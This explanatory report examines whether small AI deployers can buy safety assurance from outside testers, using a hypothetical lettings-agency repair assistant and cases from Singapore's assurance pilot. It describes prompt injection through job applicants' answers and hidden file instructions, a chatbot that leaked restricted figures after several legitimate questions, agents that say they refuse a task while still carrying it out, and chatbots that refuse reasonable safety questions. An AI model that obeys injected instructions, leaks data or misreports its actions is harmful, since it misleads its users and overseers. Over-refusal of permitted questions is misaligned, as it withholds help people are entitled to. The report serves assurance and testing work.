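# Can small organisations that deploy AI buy safety capability from outside testers and auditors?

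## Small deployers, assurance providers and the meaning of safety capability

AI assurance means checking an AI system, or the organisation around it, and reporting the result so that others can rely on it. It borrows from software testing, security testing and financial auditing, and several hundred firms in the UK now sell some form of it. Their possible customers include developers, which build AI models, and deployers, which use AI systems in their own work or offer them to customers, usually without having built the underlying model. Small deployers, meaning those with fewer than about 250 staff and no specialist AI testing team, mostly cannot hire people to test the AI they buy, as a large bank can, so outside firms offer to do the checking for a fee. The outside firm's work may substitute for skills the deployer lacks, teach its staff those skills, or produce little more than a document.

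Organisations with less technical expertise seem to rely more on outside testers. In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. Organisations with strong technical staff did most of their own testing, while those with less expertise were more likely to give most of it to outsiders. One intelligence organisation used external tools only for certain specialist tasks. The police, by contrast, gave the accuracy and bias testing of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which passed work on to a private company. None of these bodies is small, but if the pattern also holds for small organisations, those that depend most on outside testing are also the least able to judge it.

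According to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, 16% of UK firms had adopted AI by early 2025, and the rate among larger firms was more than double that among smaller ones. But small firms far outnumber large ones, so even a low adoption rate means many small deployers.

### An assistant that books repairs

A hypothetical lettings agency with 40 staff manages rented homes for landlords. Its website has a chat assistant for tenants. When a tenant reports a broken boiler, the assistant asks a few questions, works out how urgent the job is and books a contractor. The agency bought the assistant from a vendor, which built it on a language model trained by a much larger developer. The agency supplied only a list of contractors, some house rules (who pays for what, which faults count as emergencies) and permission to spend landlords' money.

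The agency is invented, but its assistant could go wrong in ordinary ways. It could schedule a report of a gas smell for the following week, tell a tenant to pay for a repair that the landlord owes, give out a neighbour's phone number, or let a persistent prankster talk it into arranging repeated night call-outs.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law in the UK. Under its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A breach can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, plus compensation to customers. The CMA expects a business to test an agent before releasing it and to have someone with suitable experience regularly review its exchanges. It also expects the business to correct the agent quickly when it goes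 wrong, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable people, who may well include a tenant without heating in January. If a supplier trained the agent, the business has to check that the supplier took proper steps.

The agency must therefore vouch for something it can see only from the outside. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), officials list what an assessor may need to examine:

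- the requirements that fix what the system is for and where its limits lie;
- its inputs and outputs, training data included;
- the algorithm and its parameters;
- the arrangements for monitoring, updating and repairing it;
- the documents that describe how people manage it.

The agency could provide its house rules, transcripts of tenants' chats and perhaps a page or two on who looks after the assistant. The vendor holds the hidden instructions that steer the model and decides when to change them, while the developer holds the training data and parameters. Some assurance services need full access to a system's inner workings, often called white-box access, while others need only paperwork. On its own authority, the agency can mostly arrange only external testing, in which someone sends the assistant messages and studies what it does.

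Professional assessors also struggle to get access. For *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of UK regulators, interviewed assurance providers, who reported trouble reaching clients' systems and data, especially when a separate developer had supplied the system. Some providers had placed their own staff in the client's team or arranged remote access. Others had made sure that the client's purchase contract with the developer gave the provider a right of access. A lettings agency on a standard monthly subscription is unlikely to have the bargaining power to negotiate such a term.

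This discomfort is not limited to small firms. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), includes a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that the AI their organisation developed or deployed complied with existing UK rules. Limited understanding of assurance was among the most common reasons given for discomfort.

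### Who sells assurance, and what they hand over

Providers told the DRCF that there is no universally agreed definition of which services count as AI assurance. In Fathom's essay *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains that "AI audit" can mean either of two different jobs: reviewing how an organisation governs its systems or testing for biased outcomes. The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, sorts vendors by function into policy and compliance, technical assessment, assurance and auditing, and consulting, but adds that many firms work across several of these. It is therefore more useful for a buyer to ask what a provider will deliver than what the service is called.

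An evaluation firm provides measurements. Evaluation means running a system on a set of inputs and scoring its outputs against a stated criterion. The firm might write 400 tenant messages, feed them to the assistant and report how often the assistant chose the right urgency. A good report includes the messages and the scoring rule as well as the score, so that others can repeat the test. In Fathom's essay, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, distinguishes an evaluation from a benchmark, which is a ready-made test. An evaluation involves deciding the scope, choosing the methods and analysing the results, and a benchmark is at most one tool within it. No ready-made test exists for this agency's repair rules, so somebody would have to write one.

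Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. It is most similar to penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to report its weaknesses. A red-teaming vendor's staff might pose as a tenant and try to extract a neighbour's details or book work on a house they do not rent. Their report describes which attacks succeeded, how to reproduce them and how serious the consequences would be. It does not give a failure rate, because the staff looked for failures and did not sample ordinary use.

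An auditor assesses an organisation against stated criteria and issues a formal finding that it meets them or falls short in specified respects. The auditor may never send the assistant a message, because a governance audit can consist of interviews and documents. Certification goes further and provides a statement for outsiders that a system or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation bodies, such as the UK's national service, UKAS, officially confirm that an assessor is competent and impartial. In late 2024, DSIT found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK. By September 2025, according to the UK government, UKAS was running a pilot to accredit bodies that certify how organisations manage AI.

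Any of these sellers may be a third party, meaning an assessor that neither built nor uses the system, but the name of the service does not guarantee this or reveal much about the depth of the assessment. The DRCF found outputs that ranged from light advice to a check of a system's whole life cycle. Larger providers were more likely to offer a full technical audit with bespoke recommendations, while smaller, less experienced ones often sold a more hands-off audit of governance. A small deployer that buys a cheaper service may therefore get a review of its paperwork when it wanted a test of its assistant.

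Many buyers would not know to ask about the difference. In DSIT's survey, 98% of respondents were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with compliance audits, but only 35% with red teaming. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes assurance work so far as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Shea Brown, head of the assurance firm BABL AI, says in the essay from Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate".

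### Assurance bought and assurance inherited

When the agency asks its vendor whether the assistant is safe, the vendor will probably send a certificate or a summary of test results. This is inherited assurance, meaning that the vendor or the developer paid for it, chose its scope and can show it to every customer. Bought assurance is a check that the agency commissions on its own assistant, with the agency's rules and contractor details loaded.

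Inherited assurance has advantages. Developers know how their model was built and can let an assessor examine parts of it that a lettings agency cannot access, and thousands of customers share the cost of one thorough check. If the model tends to reveal private data when users press it, the developer's testers are much better placed than the agency to find and fix the problem.

The certificate cannot cover how the agency uses the assistant. The same model may be used in customer service, a clinic or a loan office, and Fathom points out that each use has different failure modes and a different standard for a good answer. The vendor's assessor did not know that this agency treats a broken lock as an emergency on the ground floor and as routine on the third. A certificate for the vendor's management may not involve testing any assistant. The supplier also has its own reasons for choosing what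 to examine, and DSIT notes that in-house assurers and the system's users may have different appetites for risk. Under the CMA's guidance, the supplier's evidence can help the agency show that it checked, but the agency is still responsible for what its assistant tells a tenant.

A small deployer needs some of both, and the practical difficulty is covering the gap between them. The vendor's certificate and the agency's own test can both miss a fault that arises between the model and the house rules, because each side assumed the other had checked for it.

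### How large the market is

DSIT estimated in November 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK. They employed about 12,572 people and generated about £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the goods and services used to produce it. The consultancy Frontier Economics, which produced the estimate, argues in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* that supply and demand both remain below their potential, partly because buyers and sellers lack information about each other.

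The 524 firms include 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that offer assurance as one of several lines of business, 33 in-house adopters and 84 specialists whose core business is assurance. The specialists make up about 16% of the firms but account for £0.36 billion of the value added, or about 36%. A developer can be counted among the 524 even if it is not a third party to the system it checks. The UK government describes third-party firms as a relatively small portion of the market.

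The 2025 roadmap puts 524 companies in the market but also says the November 2024 analysis identified an estimated 161 "UK-based assurance firms". The most likely explanation is that 524 counts every firm that sells assurance in the UK, including foreign companies, while 161 counts only those based there. Neither document shows how the 161 was calculated, so this reading rests on the wording. Figures for a neighbouring market make it plausible. DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) found that only 48% of the firms selling AI security in the UK had their headquarters there, and 38% had theirs in the United States. If the 161 include the 84 specialists, all of them UK-based, then only 77 of the other 440 firms are UK-based.

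Fewer suppliers still are relevant to the lettings agency, because DSIT found that the specialists mainly serve financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, and that roughly half or more of all suppliers are in London. The AI-security study counted 66 firms, and Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* puts the median firm at 16 UK staff, so the agency could easily be larger than the company that tests its assistant. Suppliers' quality is harder to establish than their size. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported that the government and BCS, the professional body for IT, launched a consortium in June 2026, and its work to improve quality is still at an early stage.

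### Five tasks and a chain of four factors

Whether a purchase makes the agency safer depends on what the agency can do before and after the tester's visit. Safety capability is a deployer's ability to choose what to check, get faults found, understand them, repair or withdraw the system, and notice when things change. Because outsiders can be hired to find faults, a deployer can have full safety capability without a tester on its staff, provided it can commission one and use the results.

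Someone at the agency has to decide that gas leaks matter more than the assistant's politeness, and then send the difficult test messages. Suppose the report shows that the assistant books a routine visit for one gas message in twelve. Staff must work out whether the cause is the house rules, the vendor's instructions or the model, because that determines whether to rewrite the rule, press the vendor, or stop the assistant handling gas calls and show a phone number instead. When the vendor moves to a newer model in March, someone has to notice and ask whether the remedy still works.

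Outside providers sell the second task most readily. Many also propose remedies, and the DRCF found that larger providers are closely involved in addressing the gaps they identify, but the client remains responsible for putting remedies in place. Checkbox compliance occurs when a purchase meets the form of a requirement without reducing the risk behind it. Providers warned the DRCF that standards without enforceable regulation can turn assurance into checkbox compliance.

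A little arithmetic shows how the tasks depend on one another. Take all the harm that the assistant would cause over the next year if nobody checked it. Then:

share of harm prevented = share in scope × share of that found × share of that repaired × share of repairs still valid when needed

All four shares are measured by the amount of harm rather than the number of faults, so one missed gas leak can outweigh fifty clumsy replies. The share in scope is the part of the harm that comes from the kinds of fault the check covers, so it depends on choosing those kinds well. The share found is the part of the in-scope harm whose causes the tester uncovers. The share repaired is the part of the found harm that someone then removes by fixing or withdrawing the system, which requires both understanding the fault and having the power to act. The last share is the part of the repaired harm for which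 the remedy still works when a tenant needs it.

Each factor is conditional on the one before. If the third factor is 0.5, half of the *found* harm goes away, not half of all harm. Multiplying the factors is therefore exact, even if they are not independent.

If the factors are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 (illustrative values, not measurements), then 700 of every 1,000 units of harm are in scope. The tester finds the causes of 420, the agency and its vendor repair the causes of 210, and the repairs for 168 still hold when needed. The purchase prevents about 17% of the harm, even though no factor is below 0.5.

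| Case | In scope | Found | Repaired | Still valid | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.168 |
| Better detection | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.252 |
| Perfect detection | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.280 |
| Better repair | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.302 |

Raising repair to 0.9 does more than raising detection to 0.9 because repair started lower. The first change multiplies the result by 1.8 and the second by 1.5. On these numbers, even a tester who missed nothing would do less good than the original tester working for a client who repaired 90% of the problems reported. The order could reverse with other starting values. For example, an agency that already fixes every reported problem but hired a careless tester would gain more by spending on better testing.

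The table changes one factor at a time, but in a real purchase several may change together. A better tester will tend to find subtler faults, perhaps in the vendor's instructions or the model, where the agency has the least power to change anything. If detection rises to 0.9 and this lowers the share repaired from 0.5 to 0.4, the harm prevented is 0.202 instead of 0.252. If the share repaired falls to a third, the better test prevents no more harm than the weaker one.

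## Deciding what to test when the buyer is not an expert

Before testing begins, the buyer and the tester decide which possible harms it will cover, and even careful testing cannot find a fault that nobody thought to look for. The lettings agency knows its tenants, its contractors and the harm a missed gas leak could do, while a testing firm knows how language models fail. The public record of a pilot in Singapore shows in detail how deployers and testers combine what they know.

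### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. In February 2025 the two launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), about half of the 33 organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including the UK, the US and Taiwan. Some deployers and testers found each other, and the organisers matched the others. Each application had to be live or intended for release, and the tester had to be a third party. The tests had to cover the whole application, so reviewing paperwork or testing only the underlying model did not qualify.

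Twelve of the applications served staff and five served customers or the public. They included a hospital's summariser of medical reports, an airport's virtual concierge, a bank's drafting tool for client emails and an assistant for investigating money laundering. Sixteen were live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. In 12 cases, a person in the workflow could catch a bad output. Only three used a model to direct a multi-step process, as the lettings assistant does.

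Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and the pairs tested as many of them as time allowed. Inaccuracy was the most common, coming up in 15 of the 17 cases. Unsafe content and breaches of industry or company rules came up in nine cases each, damage to reputation and unfair bias in five each, and security and the disclosure of private data in three each.

Only five of the 17 pairs used ready-made benchmarks. They used them for general risks such as toxic content, and the benchmarks were no help where the right answer lay in the deployer's own documents. Nine pairs used test data specific to the application, ten simulated unusual situations and seven did red teaming, with many pairs combining methods. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* explains that benchmarks fall short because a model that tops a public leaderboard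 may still fail once someone connects it to particular documents and filters and uses it in long conversations. Testing the specific application takes work, and 13 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data.

### Five steps from a use to a test

Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, one of the assurance firms in the pilot, said: "Running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part." The hard part, for him, was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret the results. The work before a test falls into five steps, and each side brings something different to every one of them. For the lettings assistant, the division might look like this:

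| Step | Only the agency knows | Only the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the use | Tenants write at all hours, and nobody looks at a booking before morning | Which details of a set-up create openings for failure |
| List the harms | A missed gas leak could kill, and a wrong bill starts a dispute | How language models fail, including ways that users rarely notice |
| Rank them | How bad each harm would be, and for whom | How often similar systems fail that way, and how hard it is to test for |
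| Decide what is good enough | Which errors it can live with | What a score really measures |
| Find or build test data | Old repair requests in tenants' own words | How to vary those requests and write hostile ones |

An incomplete description of how a system will be used can leave a risk out of the test. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, sells software that scores job applicants' answers to interview questions. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) records that security was out of scope because employers use the tool internally. But applicants write the answers that the model reads, so an applicant could try to put instructions to the model in an answer. A description of the use should therefore list everyone whose words reach the system and everyone who sees its output.

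Deployers tend to think of harms as consequences, and testers have to turn those into failures they can measure. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025), a multinational insurer offered driving advice on its website and feared that wrong advice would damage its reputation. Its tester, Verify AI, translated this worry into six kinds of failure: invented facts, refusals of legitimate questions, inconsistent answers, harmful content, bias and vulnerability to malicious prompts. A non-expert could easily have left refusals off the list, but many of the answers first counted as errors turned out to be refusals, often of reasonable questions about safety.

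The pairs ranked risks in two ways. Some began with a comprehensive list, often tied to regulations, and rated each item for the application. Others began with what mattered to the deployer and the people affected, and looked at the official lists later, if at all. The AI Verify Foundation found the first approach more reassuring where a regulator might ask questions. The second was often faster, though the deployer might have to justify its choices afterwards. The pairs testing two public-facing chatbots took the second approach. One of these chatbots, from the supplier Fourtitude, answers customers of Malaysian public bodies and utilities, and is the application in the pilot most like the lettings assistant. Fourtitude worried about offending religious, racial and cultural sensitivities in Malaysia. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes the platform that Fourtitude's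 tester, AIDX, already had, with ten types of attack. AIDX wrote opening prompts to suit the Malaysian setting.

Deciding what counts as good enough needs the most expertise in the subject. Changi General Hospital in Singapore used a language model to summarise colonoscopy results and recommend when patients should return. It had already tried an off-the-shelf score for the quality of summaries, but such scores may give every statement equal weight, whereas a wrong number of polyps can make the whole summary useless. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the tester, SoftServe, instead checked eight key facts and the final recommendation separately. SoftServe used about 100 anonymised reports for which the hospital and its experts had supplied the correct answers, and the two sides spent a total of about 30 hours on the work. In some cases the model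 extracted a fact wrongly but still made the right recommendation, so a test of the recommendation alone would have missed the error.

Mind Interview's criteria show how much thresholds can vary in strictness. For bias, it used the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, under which each group's rate of favourable scores should be at least 80% of the best-scoring group's rate. For quality, it required good answers to score above the average and bad answers below it. The quality criterion is lenient, because a tool could meet it and still score an excellent applicant barely higher than a mediocre one.

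The test of CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages on WhatsApp, shows how much work good test data can take. The service's worst failure would be to vouch for a scam. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025), the tester, Advai, first ran 450 benchmark prompts, most of them from public collections, but these turned out to be a poor measure of the service's robustness. Advai's experts then wrote 386 prompts and used language models to generate 380 more in the same style. Advai spent 115 hours on human evaluation, six on connecting to the service and 16 on building the semi-automated tests. Verify AI's test of the insurer's chatbot used far more queries, about 160,000, but software generated and scored nearly all of them.

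The pilot needed subject experts at every stage. They narrowed the list of risks, chose measures, labelled test data, checked the automated scoring, which makes its own errors, and interpreted the results. The AI Verify Foundation adds that participants accepted this in theory but underestimated how much of the experts' time it would take. At the lettings agency, the expert is whoever has handled repairs for ten years, and that person probably has little time to spare for testing.

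Three case studies list the deployer's and tester's hours separately. The insurer's technical team spent about eight hours in meetings, while Verify AI spent 38 hours. Unique, which makes an investment research assistant, spent about 16 hours and its tester about 60, according to Unique's *AI Verify Foundation*. In a later test, the property group City Developments spent about 50 hours and its tester 240. Each deployer still had to supply between a sixth and just over a fifth of the total hours.

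### What the pilot can tell a small deployer

Only one of the 17 deployers, CheckMate, is clearly small. The foundation gave no staff numbers, but most of the others are plainly large companies or public bodies, such as Standard Chartered, Changi Airport Group and the drug company MSD. Five more, including Mind Interview and Fourtitude, were suppliers that intended their products for other businesses. Some of them may be small, but they resemble the lettings agency's vendor rather than the agency. Even CheckMate differs from the agency, because it runs its own system and could give Advai access to the logs. No case clearly matches a small firm that bought its assistant from someone else.

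The pilot also cannot show that this kind of scoping prevents harm. The deployers were volunteers, and probably took testing more seriously than most. The pilot had no comparison group of similar organisations that scoped their tests differently or went without, and nobody measured harm afterwards. The organisers deliberately did not ask for the test results, so the public record is mostly about methods and gives good evidence of what the work involves, but only weak evidence of what it achieves.

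The pilot's permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total evidently includes the pilot, because the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. The newer cases include a chatbot for children, an accounting app and a legal search tool. Like the first 17, they are not a random sample. The entry rules in the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) asked for applications that would teach the organisers something new, a criterion that an ordinary customer-service bot might not meet.

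Test results are still confidential by default, but some newer case studies include more of what the testers found. The AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* describes an internal chatbot that lets City Developments' managers ask about property, finance and hotels. The company knew which managers could see which figures, so its tester, Knovel Engineering, had a precise criterion. Knovel tried seven accounts with different permissions against four areas of data. The chatbot refused direct requests for forbidden figures. After several legitimate questions, however, it complied with an indirectly worded request that it had refused at the start of a fresh conversation. A retest confirmed that the company had fixed this, but the chatbot had also begun refusing to explain its reasoning.

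### Carnegie Mellon's prototype

The pairs in Singapore started from an application that already existed. Assessors can also ask whether an organisation had good reason to use AI at all. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a prototype from Carnegie Mellon University that covers a system from the first idea to monitoring in use. They designed it for outside experts, who would ideally return after each stage.

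The assessor first identifies who fills each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. One person may fill several. A responsibility matrix shows how much responsibility each role carries at each stage of the system's life, so the assessor knows whom to ask about what. The assessor then interviews these people, using a set of questions for each role, and also collects data, code and documents.

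The assessor then applies a maturity matrix, which describes four levels of practice: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The assessor rates each topic twice, once for the process people followed and once for the outcome. On fit with existing work, for example, a team is lagging on process if it never considered how people do the task today. The description of the next level up also serves as a recommendation. Finally, the assessor gives the whole system one of four grades, the first of which means the assessor had too little access to judge. A lettings agency with an uncooperative vendor could get that grade even if its assistant worked well.

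Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 staff. At a private firm, they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. The interviews revealed problems that no test of outputs would. Leaders at the private firm had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that it was feasible, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for".

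The researchers also gave six experts in assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views. Most thought the prototype comprehensive and usable, but they were judging it from a description. Three pointed out that it would need changes for companies that use other people's models, as nearly every small deployer does. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. An end-user of the housing tool found the questions so far from their usual way of thinking that they doubted their answers had helped.

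Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory. They collected no performance data or other records of outcomes from either system, so the half of the maturity matrix that relies on such records remains largely untried. A 40-person agency has little use for the full method, but the interviews would work well there. Spending an hour interviewing the person who took repair calls before the assistant was introduced would probably improve the scope of the test more than any grade would.

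### One assistant, two scopes

Suppose a vendor offers the agency a standard package covering four risks: hallucination (invented facts), undesirable content, disclosure of private data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. These are the baseline risks in Singapore's free testing guidance. The AI Verify Foundation presents them as a starting point and adds risks specific to each use. A vendor has a commercial reason to stop at the baseline, because it can sell much the same tests to every customer.

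The package would test whether the assistant gives out a neighbour's phone number or lets a prankster order night call-outs, but it would miss most mistakes about repairs. For example, "A plumber will come on Tuesday" is polite, reveals no private information and may be true, but it is the wrong reply to a tenant with water coming through the ceiling. A ready-made hallucination test also would not cover the agency's rules on who pays.

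The agency could instead start from its complaints log. Tenants complain when the heating stays off for a week, when they have to pay for the landlord's boiler, or when two plumbers arrive or none does. Because the log describes these faults in tenants' own words, it provides test data as well as a list of harms. But it includes only problems that have already happened and that somebody noticed. There may not have been a gas leak since the agency started using the assistant. A tenant whose number has been disclosed may not know, and a tenant with poor English who waits longer than the neighbours has no way to compare.

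The figures below are invented. They divide 1,000 units of harm among eight sources.

| Source of harm | Units | In the vendor's package | In the complaints log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late response to a gas leak | 250 | No | No |
| Late response to other urgent faults | 150 | No | Yes |
| Tenant pays for the landlord's repair | 150 | No | Yes |
| Missed or duplicate bookings | 100 | No | Yes |
| Disclosure of personal details | 120 | Yes | No |
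| Pranks and fraud | 80 | Yes | No |
| Slower service for tenants with poor English | 100 | No | No |
| Invented facts and offensive replies | 50 | Yes | No |

The vendor's package puts 25% of the harm in scope and the log 40%. They do not overlap here, so together they cover 65%, but they leave out the gas leak, the largest item. The agency can add it without technical knowledge by asking the repairs staff what the worst possible mistake would be, whether or not it has ever happened. That raises the scope to 90%. The remaining 10% is slower service for some tenants, which an experienced tester should suggest testing because neither the staff nor the tenants are likely to notice it.

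If the other factors keep their earlier illustrative values (0.6 found, 0.5 repaired and 0.8 still valid), the vendor's package alone prevents 60 units of harm and the log alone prevents 96. Together they prevent 156, and adding the gas leak raises this to 216. But a wider scope on the same budget leaves less time for each risk, so the tester would probably find a smaller share of the faults. On these numbers, adding the gas leak is worthwhile as long as that share stays above about 0.43.

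## How purchased tests find faults, and what a clean result shows

After the lettings agency and its tester agree which harms to cover, the tester gets access to the assistant, sends it messages, decides which replies count as failures and reports them. Choices at each step change what the result means, and a report that lists no failures is the hardest to interpret.

### From access to report

The tester first needs access to the assistant, ideally through a copy that the vendor sets up with the agency's house rules, invented tenants and a contractor list of fake numbers. On the live assistant, a test message about a burst pipe could send out a real plumber. The copy has to match the live assistant, so the tester records the date, version and settings. The tester also needs written permission from the vendor and, through the vendor, from the developer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a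 study of automated scoring, left out commercial models partly because providers often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests. A suspension mid-test could leave the agency's tenants with no way to report repairs.

The tester then assembles the inputs. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-commercial exercise that followed much the same steps, run by government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. The institutes tested two AI agents that, like the lettings assistant, could act through software tools. They put together 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of sensitive information. Most came from public collections, and Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones. The team turned questions into instructions, so "how can I do this" became "do this for me". The tools only simulated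 their effects, so no agent could move real money, but this made the test less realistic.

Before scoring anything, the tester needs a rule for what counts as a failure. Seah and colleagues wrote separate rules for three situations:

- If the user asked for something plainly malicious, the agent passed only by refusing.
- If the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agent had to ignore the instruction. It failed if it obeyed, and it also failed if it refused the harmless request.
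- If the request was harmless but ambiguous or risky, the agent could pass by asking a question or by finishing the job safely.

Under these rules, an agent that refuses everything does badly. The scorers checked every tool call as well as the final message, because an agent can say it has refused a task and still carry it out. A tester who sees only the lettings assistant's chat window can read "I've booked an emergency engineer" but cannot tell whether the booking exists.

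Two other AI models then judged each run, and people also labelled the runs. These people could see the models' verdicts, which may have influenced their labels. A buyer who wants to know how well an automated judge works should ask for people to label a sample without seeing its verdicts.

After scoring, someone reads the apparent failures, discards the false alarms, repeats the real ones to see how often they recur, and groups those that seem to share a cause. For example, twelve mishandled gas messages may all come from one badly worded house rule. For each fault, the report should give the message, the reply, the action that followed, the number of failures out of the number of tries, and the likely harm. It should also list what the tester left out.

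Red teaming goes through the same stages, but the testers choose each message based on the last reply and often stop once they succeed. The agency and the red team therefore agree beforehand on a time limit, what is off limits, and whom to call if the team finds something dangerous early in the test.

### What a tester can learn from outside

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the minimum conditions that a standard called AEF-1 sets for an independent evaluation. The evaluator must be able to ask the system any question, and ideally can also examine the model's internals. They must have enough time and computing power to explore, and must control the scope, methods and presentation of results. The agency can give the tester time and control over the work, but the vendor may cap the number of messages, and only the developer can give access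 to the model's internals.

For the lettings assistant, each extra kind of access answers a different question:

| The tester can see | The tester can find out | The tester still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The chat window | How the assistant replies to particular messages | Whether its actions match its replies |
| Booking records and logs too | What the assistant actually did | Which component caused a fault |
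| The vendor's instructions and settings too | Whether those instructions clash with the house rules | Why the model misreads a message |
| The model's internals too | Some of what happens inside the model as it replies | Whether a fault remains that current methods cannot reveal |

Outside testing is good at proving that a fault exists. One transcript in which the assistant responds to a gas leak by booking a repair for next Thursday is enough proof, and nobody needs to understand the model to see the problem. Sometimes a tester can also narrow down the cause. If the fault disappears when the agency removes one house rule from the test copy, that rule is probably involved.

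Outside testing cannot show that the assistant has no other faults. A problem that appears only after a particular combination of address, date and wording may never come up in the tests. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, argue that evaluators who can only query a system cannot rigorously test many safety properties, however much freedom they have in designing the tests.

Developers' own audits have limits too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the leading developers. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and they could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and the lowest corresponds to the best current practice. An audit that the agency inherits from the developer therefore probably rests partly on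 the developer's word.

### No failures in 5,000 conversations

Suppose the tester sends 5,000 messages and finds no failures. The assistant could still fail sometimes, but simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on its failure rate.

If the assistant fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

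(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 5,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.06%, or 60 failures in 100,000 conversations. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of 5,000 would happen less than one time in 20. An agency whose assistant handles 20,000 conversations a year could have 12 failures a year and still be within the bound. With 400 clean trials the bound is 0.75%, and with 100 it is 3%.

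The true rate may be far below the bound, which holds only if the trials are independent, resemble real use and are scored correctly. Commercial tests often fall short on all three.

The trials aren't independent if the tester has too few original messages. Software can turn 50 repair requests into 5,000 by rewording each one a hundred times, but an assistant that understands one version will probably understand most of the others. In the worst case, the run provides little more evidence than 50 trials, for which the bound is about 6%.

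Testers can learn little about the worst harms even from a perfectly representative sample, because those harms are rare. If one conversation in 200 concerns gas, 5,000 ordinary conversations include about 25 gas reports. Even if the assistant handles all 25 properly, the upper bound on its failure rate for gas reports is still 11%. The agency would do better to pay for 300 varied gas messages, which would lower the bound to 1% if the assistant handled them all properly, and to report that result separately. Including the extra messages in an overall score would distort it, because gas would make up a far larger share of the test than of real use.

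### Why attacks do not give a failure rate

The 3/n rule does not apply to red teaming, because the attempts are not independent and do not sample ordinary use. If a red team succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, that does not mean the assistant fails 30% of tenants. Real pranksters may succeed even if every red-team attempt fails, because they may have more patience or a different idea.

Vendors still like to report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* why such rates are often not comparable. The rate usually counts the goals attackers achieved, not the individual attempts that worked, so it rises with the number of tries. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In one published comparison, a new method scored 0.89 and an established one 0.31, but the new method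 chose the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the established one had a single reply.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests from another study, without any attack method, 50 times each to a model whose settings made its replies vary widely. By the judge's count, the model complied at least once with 83% of them. Some of the requests were hardly harmful. Complying with only one of ten political activity requests would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, and complying with two clearly would not.

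The number of tries also matters to the lettings agency. If a trick for ordering a false call-out works once in a hundred attempts, a bored teenager who tries it 70 times has about an even chance of success. A vendor could therefore report the success rate of the same trick as 1% per attempt or 50% over 70 attempts.

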